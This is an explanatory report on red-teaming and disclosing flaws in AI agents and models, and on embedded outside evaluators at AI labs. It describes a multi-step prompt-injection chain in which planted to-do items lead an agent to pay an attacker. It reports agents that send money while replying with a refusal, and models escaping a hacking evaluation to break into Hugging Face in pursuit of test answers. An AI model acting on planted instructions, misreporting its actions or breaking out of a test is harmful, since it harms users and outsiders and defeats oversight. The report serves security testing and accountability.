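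A company could estimate how many flaws it is missing by having two teams test the same product independently. Suppose the first team finds 20 flaws and the second finds 15, and 10 of these are found by both. The second team found half of the first team's flaws, so it probably found about half of all the flaws, which makes the total about 30. Together, the teams found 25, leaving perhaps five. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. The estimate will be too low if both teams favour the same techniques, because they will find the same easy flaws and miss the same hard ones. Even so, a rough estimate would be a better measure of the quality of testing than a count of incidents.

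A single incident is more useful for showing which test was missing or ineffective. After the Instagram takeovers, any company with a similar assistant can test how it responds to an address that isn't on file. The company can do this in an afternoon, without knowing how many other flaws Meta's testers had found.

### Attempts to test whole products

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) try to make this kind of testing repeatable in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*. They built working imitations of more than 50 services that agents use, including Gmail, Slack, PayPal and the customer database Salesforce. Testers can attack an agent there without hurting anyone, then reset everything and try again. AgentDojo, the benchmark behind many of the results in earlier sections, is much simpler. Chen and colleagues criticise it for adding malicious instructions to the end of fixed replies from its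 tools.

The benchmark has 6,682 tasks. In 3,876 of them, an attacker tries to make the agent do harm. The rest are harmless jobs that test whether a safeguard has made the agent less useful. The attacker is either the user or a stranger, who can plant text in the agent's surroundings or tamper with the description of a tool or with a "skill", a package of instructions that the agent loads for a certain kind of work. A program checks whether an attack succeeded based on what happened, such as whether money left the account.

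Some of the attacks combine several innocent-looking messages. In one, an email adds an item to the user's to-do list to update her emergency contact, and the new contact is the attacker. A Slack message adds another item, to send the emergency contact a deposit. A note in her calendar contains an instruction to work through the list, and the agent follows it and pays the attacker. A filter that checks each message separately might not flag any of them.

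All the agents were vulnerable. The highest success rate for attacks by strangers was 55.7 per cent, against agents built with Google's Agent Development Kit. When the user was the attacker, the open-source agent OpenClaw did worst, at 59.6 per cent with a DeepSeek model. Attacks on Claude Code succeeded least often, but still more than 25 per cent of the time. The agents also ran on different models, so these figures don't show how much of the difference came from the surrounding software.

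Other findings show more of what tests of the model miss. Attacks through tools and skills worked more often than attacks through emails and other outside material, perhaps because agents treat their own tools as trustworthy. Agents were also easier to trick in email and chat than in payment services. Agents built with OpenAI's and Google's kits often carried out a harmful action, such as sending money, and then replied with a refusal. A tester who read only the final reply would have concluded that the safeguard had worked.

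Chen and colleagues developed the attacks against a stand-in agent and kept those that worked. An attacker who tailored attacks to Claude Code would probably succeed more than 25 per cent of the time, though a typical first attempt by an ordinary criminal would probably be less likely to succeed. Several of the researchers work for Virtue AI, which sells security for AI systems, but the team has published the platform, so others can check the results.

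The platform also can't include a flaw that exists only in one company's software. The fault at Meta was in the code that connected the assistant to Instagram accounts, and an imitation of Gmail or PayPal has no such code. A company could use the platform to choose an agent and learn which attacks to worry about, but it would still have to attack its own installation and find out whether its staff noticed. Building the platform and its benchmark took 17 specialists more than 16,000 hours, which suggests that few companies could make an equally detailed copy of their own systems.

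Smaller companies are more likely to start with the free guides from OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security. Its *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) covers the model, how a company has built it into a product, the infrastructure it runs on and the system's behaviour in use. The *AI Testing Guide* (2025) sets out tests for the application, the model, the infrastructure and the data. OWASP also lists the ten main risks for agents, which, according to Lee's summary, include misuse of tools, abuse of permissions, corrupted memory, insecure messages between agents and tampered components. Together, the guides and the list cover every weakness in the phone company's assistant.

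These guides can't supply knowledge of the particular product. A tester can learn from a guide to look for abuse of permissions, but only the phone company can say who may change Ruth's address. A tester who works through a list one risk at a time can also miss attacks that combine several. Ravia notes that EchoLeak belonged to three categories in OWASP's older list for language model applications, and a tester who looked at each category separately might not have seen how to combine them. It would help to also list every action the assistant can take, write down who is allowed to cause it, and try to cause it as someone else. That would have exposed the flaw at Meta, and a tester who treated the sender of an email as "someone else" would at least have been looking for attacks like EchoLeak.

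Testing is also limited by time. Lee says IOActive's clients want to test more of their products, more often, but that their budgets aren't growing to match. A company in that position might reasonably test its product's most dangerous actions after every update and leave the rest for an annual review.

### When tests reached real systems

Imitation services also protect outsiders from the test. In 2026, several tests of what models can do affected real systems. These cases show that some testers had not built their tests safely, though they don't show how well products resist attackers.

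In July, OpenAI's models escaped from a test of their hacking ability, run with their refusals switched off, and broke into Hugging Face. Lee, drawing on both companies' disclosures, counts more than 17,000 actions over one weekend and says the models were after the test's answers. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated independently and concluded in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. Hugging Face's staff had trouble investigating the break-in because commercial models refused to analyse records full of attack code. They switched to an open model on their own computers, and now advise others to have one ready before an incident.

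Anthropic, Meta and Google also disclosed misconfigured evaluations in which models reached real systems, and UK AISI reported 122 such runs. A test that removes a model's refusals depends entirely on the barriers around the model, so testers need to attack those barriers before the model can. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI tightened the safety reviews that GPT-6 Astra had to pass.

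## Whether flaws are repaired and outsiders can check

Finding a flaw makes people safer only once someone repairs it. Software companies have an established process for repairing flaws, and Microsoft followed it for EchoLeak, an attack that could steal data from Copilot by email.

### How a software flaw gets repaired

The finder reports the flaw to the company privately, as Aim Labs did. The company's engineers repeat the attack to confirm that it works, and they rate how much damage it could do. The company or a coordinating body gives the flaw a number in CVE, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, so that everyone can refer to it unambiguously. Engineers then change the code, and the company announces the repair when it is ready. Customers use the number to check whether their version needs the patch. Copilot's customers did not have to do this because Microsoft runs the service itself.

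EchoLeak suited this routine because several steps of the attack relied on ordinary software that engineers can fix, such as a link filter and a list of approved addresses. A flaw in the model itself is harder to handle.

### Why a model's flaws fit the routine badly

A software bug usually appears every time someone repeats the steps that cause it, but a model's replies vary. Suppose a planted email hijacks an assistant in one try out of 20. An engineer who tries the email ten times has a 60 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong, and may reject an accurate report. Repairs are also hard to check. Even without a repair, the email would fail 20 times in a row 36 per cent of the time. The engineer would need to see about 60 failures in a row to bring that chance below 5 per cent.

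Those 60 tries would still test only the original email, and a reworded one might get through. CSET warned in an older report on flaws in machine learning that patches often fix a flaw only partly, and can be expensive or make the system perform worse. The maker of a word processor can usually fix a bug without making the program worse at its job, but a developer that tightens a filter will probably also block some honest users.

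The same flaw can also affect several companies' models. In Gray Swan's 2026 contest, one message worked on nine models with small changes. If the person who wrote it had told only one developer, the other developers' models would have stayed exposed, but publishing it would have shown attackers how to use it. A developer also can't assume that its model shares a rival's flaw. The attacks that Jain and colleagues replayed on other models worked only 12 per cent of the time, so someone has to try an attack on each model to find out whether it works.

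### Proposals for reporting model flaws

In September 2025 the UK AI Security Institute published *From bugs to bypasses*, written with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). It considers how far the routine for handling software flaws can be adapted to bypasses, which are ways around a safeguard, such as jailbreaks. It suggests principles for programmes that accept reports of bypasses, with or without payment. According to Professional Security, the two bodies drew partly on the institute's experience of judging a Gray Swan contest.

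Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* summarises the advice. Developers should define the scope clearly, so that participants know what counts as success. They should look for weaknesses themselves and deal with any they find before inviting the public. Reports should be easy to track and reproduce, for example by giving each one a unique number and providing tools for copying and sharing an attack. The two bodies warn that sorting through reports can take a lot of work, and that having a programme doesn't in itself make a model safer.

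They leave the hardest questions open, including how a developer should repair a known weakness, how companies could work together to address attacks that transfer between models, and how to rate the severity of a bypass when nobody knows where the model will be used. The same hijack is a nuisance in a chatbot that only answers questions, but could be ruinous in an agent that makes payments. They also ask how open these programmes should be, a question Parsons (2026) was still asking six months later in *Vulnerability disclosure for AI safeguards*, written for the bug-bounty company Intigriti.

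Longpre and colleagues (2025) go further in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which brings together specialists in software security, machine learning, law and policy. They make three proposals:

1. **A standard flaw report.** Finders would identify the system and version, explain how to reproduce the flaw and say which policy it violates. They would also follow agreed rules while testing.
2. **Broad disclosure programmes with a safe harbour.** Developers would accept reports on many kinds of flaw and promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith.
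3. **Shared reporting.** A coordinating centre would pass each report to everyone it might affect, including other developers and companies that build products on the model.

The shared centre would address attacks that work on several models, like the message that worked on nine. But it would hold working attacks on many companies' products, which would make it worth breaking into, and competitors would have to trust it with their weaknesses. The standard report is easier to adopt, and it would help with attacks that work only some of the time if it included the number of tries and successes. Judging each report would still take a long time, as Cattell and the other organisers found at DEF CON in 2024.

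### What bug bounties accept

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that make AI products. They found that 36 per cent had no public channel for reporting a flaw of any kind. Another 40 per cent paid for reports, and the rest accepted them without payment or only gave a contact address. Only 18 per cent mentioned AI flaws. Among companies that supply models, about half mentioned AI flaws and only 8 per cent lacked a channel. Among companies that sell data science platforms, 68 per cent had no channel.

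The policies treat different kinds of AI flaw very differently:

| Kind of flaw | Times in scope | Times out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Gaining access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Copying the model | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Invented facts | 1 | 6 |

Piao and colleagues report these results mostly as percentages, with prompt injection in scope 71 per cent of the time and jailbreaking 27 per cent. Both figures are based on a handful of policies, and if two more companies had accepted jailbreaks, the jailbreaking figure would have been 38 per cent. Policies were also changing quickly. In 2024, at least 20 companies revised what they said about AI, and more than 15 did so in the first eight months of 2025.

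Google says in its policy that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing jailbreaks completely may be impossible. In their policies, OpenAI says such problems often can't be fixed directly, and Meta says some can't be reproduced consistently. These difficulties make model flaws a bad fit for the usual process of handling software flaws, and companies have used them as reasons to turn reports away.

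Google's first reason makes sense when someone gets a chatbot to swear at him, but it doesn't apply when a jailbreak yields help with a weapon, because the victims are outside the session. Some developers therefore run a separate programme for the jailbreaks they fear most. OpenAI has a biology bounty, and Piao and colleagues quote another policy that focuses entirely on universal jailbreaks. Prompt injection is easier to fit into an ordinary bounty because it usually has an identifiable victim. Under one policy, reports qualify only if the model's output changes a victim's account or data, a rule that would have covered the Instagram takeovers.

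Companies that pay for reports of AI flaws don't seem to treat those flaws as trivial. Of the 33 programmes that publish their prices, 20 paid the same for AI flaws as for other flaws of equal severity, nine paid more than for most other flaws, and four paid less. None offered more for an AI flaw than for the worst conventional one.

### Legal protection for testers

A safe harbour is a company's promise not to take legal action against a tester who follows its rules. Someone who tries to hijack an assistant usually breaks its terms of use and may break a law against unauthorised access to computers. Without that promise, a cautious researcher might keep quiet about a flaw or never look for it.

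Piao and colleagues found a safe-harbour clause in 67 per cent of the policies that mention AI and 18 per cent of those that don't. That is about 54 companies, or a fifth of the whole sample. The rules for testers can also be vague. One policy prohibits any action that might harm the company's language models, so a tester could reasonably wonder whether a successful jailbreak counts as harm.

A company that promises not to sue testers can't stop a prosecutor from charging them, or another company from suing if they reach its data by accident, so some people want governments to protect testers. In its *Response to UK Secure AI Infrastructure Call for Information* (2026), HackerOne asks for "robust protections for good-faith researchers". HackerOne runs bug bounties for other companies and would gain from more outside testing, but independent academics such as Longpre want safe harbours too.

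### Records of flaws and repairs

CVE lists flaws in AI products, such as EchoLeak, but there is no close equivalent for flaws in the models themselves. The AI Incident Database, which takes reports from journalists, users and researchers, held 1,130 incidents up to the end of 2024. It records harm that has already happened, including discrimination and misinformation, so it is of limited use to an engineer deciding which jailbreaks to test for.

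Piao and colleagues matched 320 of the incidents to companies whose policies mention AI. Most of these incidents involved harmful content, while the policies focused on technical flaws such as unauthorised access to data. Companies may have good reasons to handle content through another channel, but someone who reports the most common kind of public failure to a bug bounty may well be told it is out of scope.

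It is harder to find out how quickly companies repair the flaws they do accept. About two-thirds of the policies that mention AI give a timetable for responding, compared with under a third of the others, but a company can meet such a timetable without repairing anything. Repair times in published cases vary widely. By its own account, OpenAI repaired the flaws in ChatGPT Agent in one business day, while Microsoft took about four months to repair EchoLeak. Piao and colleagues write that an earlier team told several companies about an attack on language software that used a single invisible character. The team got little response, and most of the companies made no repair at the time.

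These cases can't be used to estimate a repair rate, because people publicise the fastest repairs and the worst delays. A developer could provide one by publishing how many reports it accepted, the median time to repair, and the share of repairs that still worked when someone reworded the attack. The last figure matters most for models, but a developer could easily inflate it by rewording the attacks only slightly.

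### Who chooses the testers

Most people who report flaws see only the finished product. They can check whether an old attack still works, but not whether the developer ignored other reports or knew about a weakness at launch. In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring independent evaluators inside the company. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same, with "employee-like access".

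A month later, Anthropic announced its arrangement, in which independent evaluators see the evidence behind the company's decisions and publish their conclusions. Anthropic writes in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wants to account publicly for its decisions but can't publish all the evidence, because some of it would help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six people from METR, the non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, received office space, company hardware and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors.

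METR doesn't need Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic can insist on removing only certain kinds of information, such as customers' data, legally privileged exchanges and details of how its models are built. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic worries about leaks of those details because evaluators may also work for its competitors. METR can say so publicly if it thinks Anthropic has cut too much.

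UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three levels of access for outside evaluators, with METR alone at the top. Evaluators in the middle receive less information but can publish without approval. At the bottom, organisations such as SecureBio do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish the results. Anthropic calls all of them independent evaluators, so a reader who sees that phrase in a system card has to check which level it refers to.

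OpenAI named its four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Six Apollo Research staff will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them, according to the company's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception. METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work.

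Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) and Mowshowitz give more of the terms. The table compares the terms for Apollo with those for METR at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Broadly what Anthropic's own risk assessors have | Selected models, training data and records needed for four agreed questions |
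| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with a colleague | Apollo can talk freely to approved staff, but has to involve OpenAI before substantive talks with others |
| Publishing | No approval needed, with removals only in fixed categories | OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Using what staff say | No special rule reported | OpenAI must formally confirm it, or Apollo must establish it independently |
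| Disagreements | METR can publicly call the removals excessive | Apollo can explain how removals and refusals limit its conclusions |

Critics say that OpenAI's terms fall well short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that the assessors have narrow assignments and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. She considers it important to talk with staff, who can tell assessors what they are missing. Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outsiders investigating the Hugging Face break-in, called the September promise an "awkward overpromise". OpenAI had fired him and two other safety employees before the announcement. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI in many cases approves the individual members of a team.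 The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but the assessors' own announcements support much of the magazine's account.

OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. It has also given up some control over the results. If it refuses to confirm something an employee told Apollo, Apollo can report the refusal. This is a real safeguard, but it depends on employees talking to Apollo, and they may be less candid when OpenAI has to approve the conversation.

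Even generous access is of little use without enough people and time. Mother Jones reports that the three outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had six days on site and so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, described the agents' work as often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects METR's team to spend most of its time keeping up with the documents. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but Krell points out that banks get teams of them. Those examiners also answer to a regulator, whereas Anthropic invited METR and could presumably not invite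 it again.

None of the four assessments at OpenAI is mainly about whether a stranger's email can hijack an assistant, or whether the company has repaired the flaws that outsiders reported. METR's position at Anthropic looks more useful for checking these things, because it can publish on incidents and safety practices in general. METR could choose to compare Anthropic's list of reported flaws with its list of repairs.

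### What the law requires

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to conduct and document adversarial testing. They may do the testing themselves. The European Commission checks compliance through its AI Office. It has been able to fine these developers since August 2026 and has requested information this year.

An Illinois law, SB 315, will require annual audits from 2028, and California plans to create a registry of auditors. How much an audit reveals about security will depend on whether the auditors attack the systems themselves or only read the company's account of its own attacks.

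In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September 2026, six companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, but according to ITPro, OpenAI presented its four assessments partly as meeting this commitment. Mowshowitz notes that the announcement didn't mention Altman's earlier, stronger promise. Government institutes also work with developers on a voluntary basis, as UK AISI says of its own work with Anthropic and OpenAI.

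Lawsuits can also force a company to produce documents that no outside tester would have seen, though usually only after the harm has been done. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in November, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", including the Hugging Face break-in.

### The case for testing in private

Developers have good reasons to do much of the security testing themselves and to keep some of it confidential. Their staff can attack an unfinished model months before any outsider could use it, using material that no customer sees. A tester who sits near the engineers can also show them a flaw and attack the repair the same day, while an outsider may wait weeks for someone to read a report.

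Confidentiality protects the public as well as the company. A software company that publishes a flaw normally has a patch to offer, but an AI developer that publishes a universal jailbreak may have blocked only that wording. The published description could help people find another jailbreak or break another company's model. Anthropic and OpenAI have the strongest safeguards in FAR.AI's tests, and both do much of their testing privately, so secrecy is evidently compatible with good security.

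UK AISI's work on OpenAI's biological safeguards shows that outsiders can have many of the same advantages as a developer's own testers, and the public saw none of the jailbreaks it found. A developer can therefore give testers deep access and keep the work confidential without doing all the testing itself. But it needs testers it can trust, and there are few of them. Because the skills are rare, it is also hard to find evaluators who have never worked for a developer or hoped to.

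The argument about helping attackers also doesn't justify everything companies tend to withhold. It is a good reason to withhold a working attack or the details of a filter, but not the number of serious flaws testers reported, how many the company has repaired, or whether it launched the product with some still open. A company might prefer to keep this information private because it would be embarrassing or relevant in court. An outsider with METR's terms could publish it without revealing any jailbreaks.
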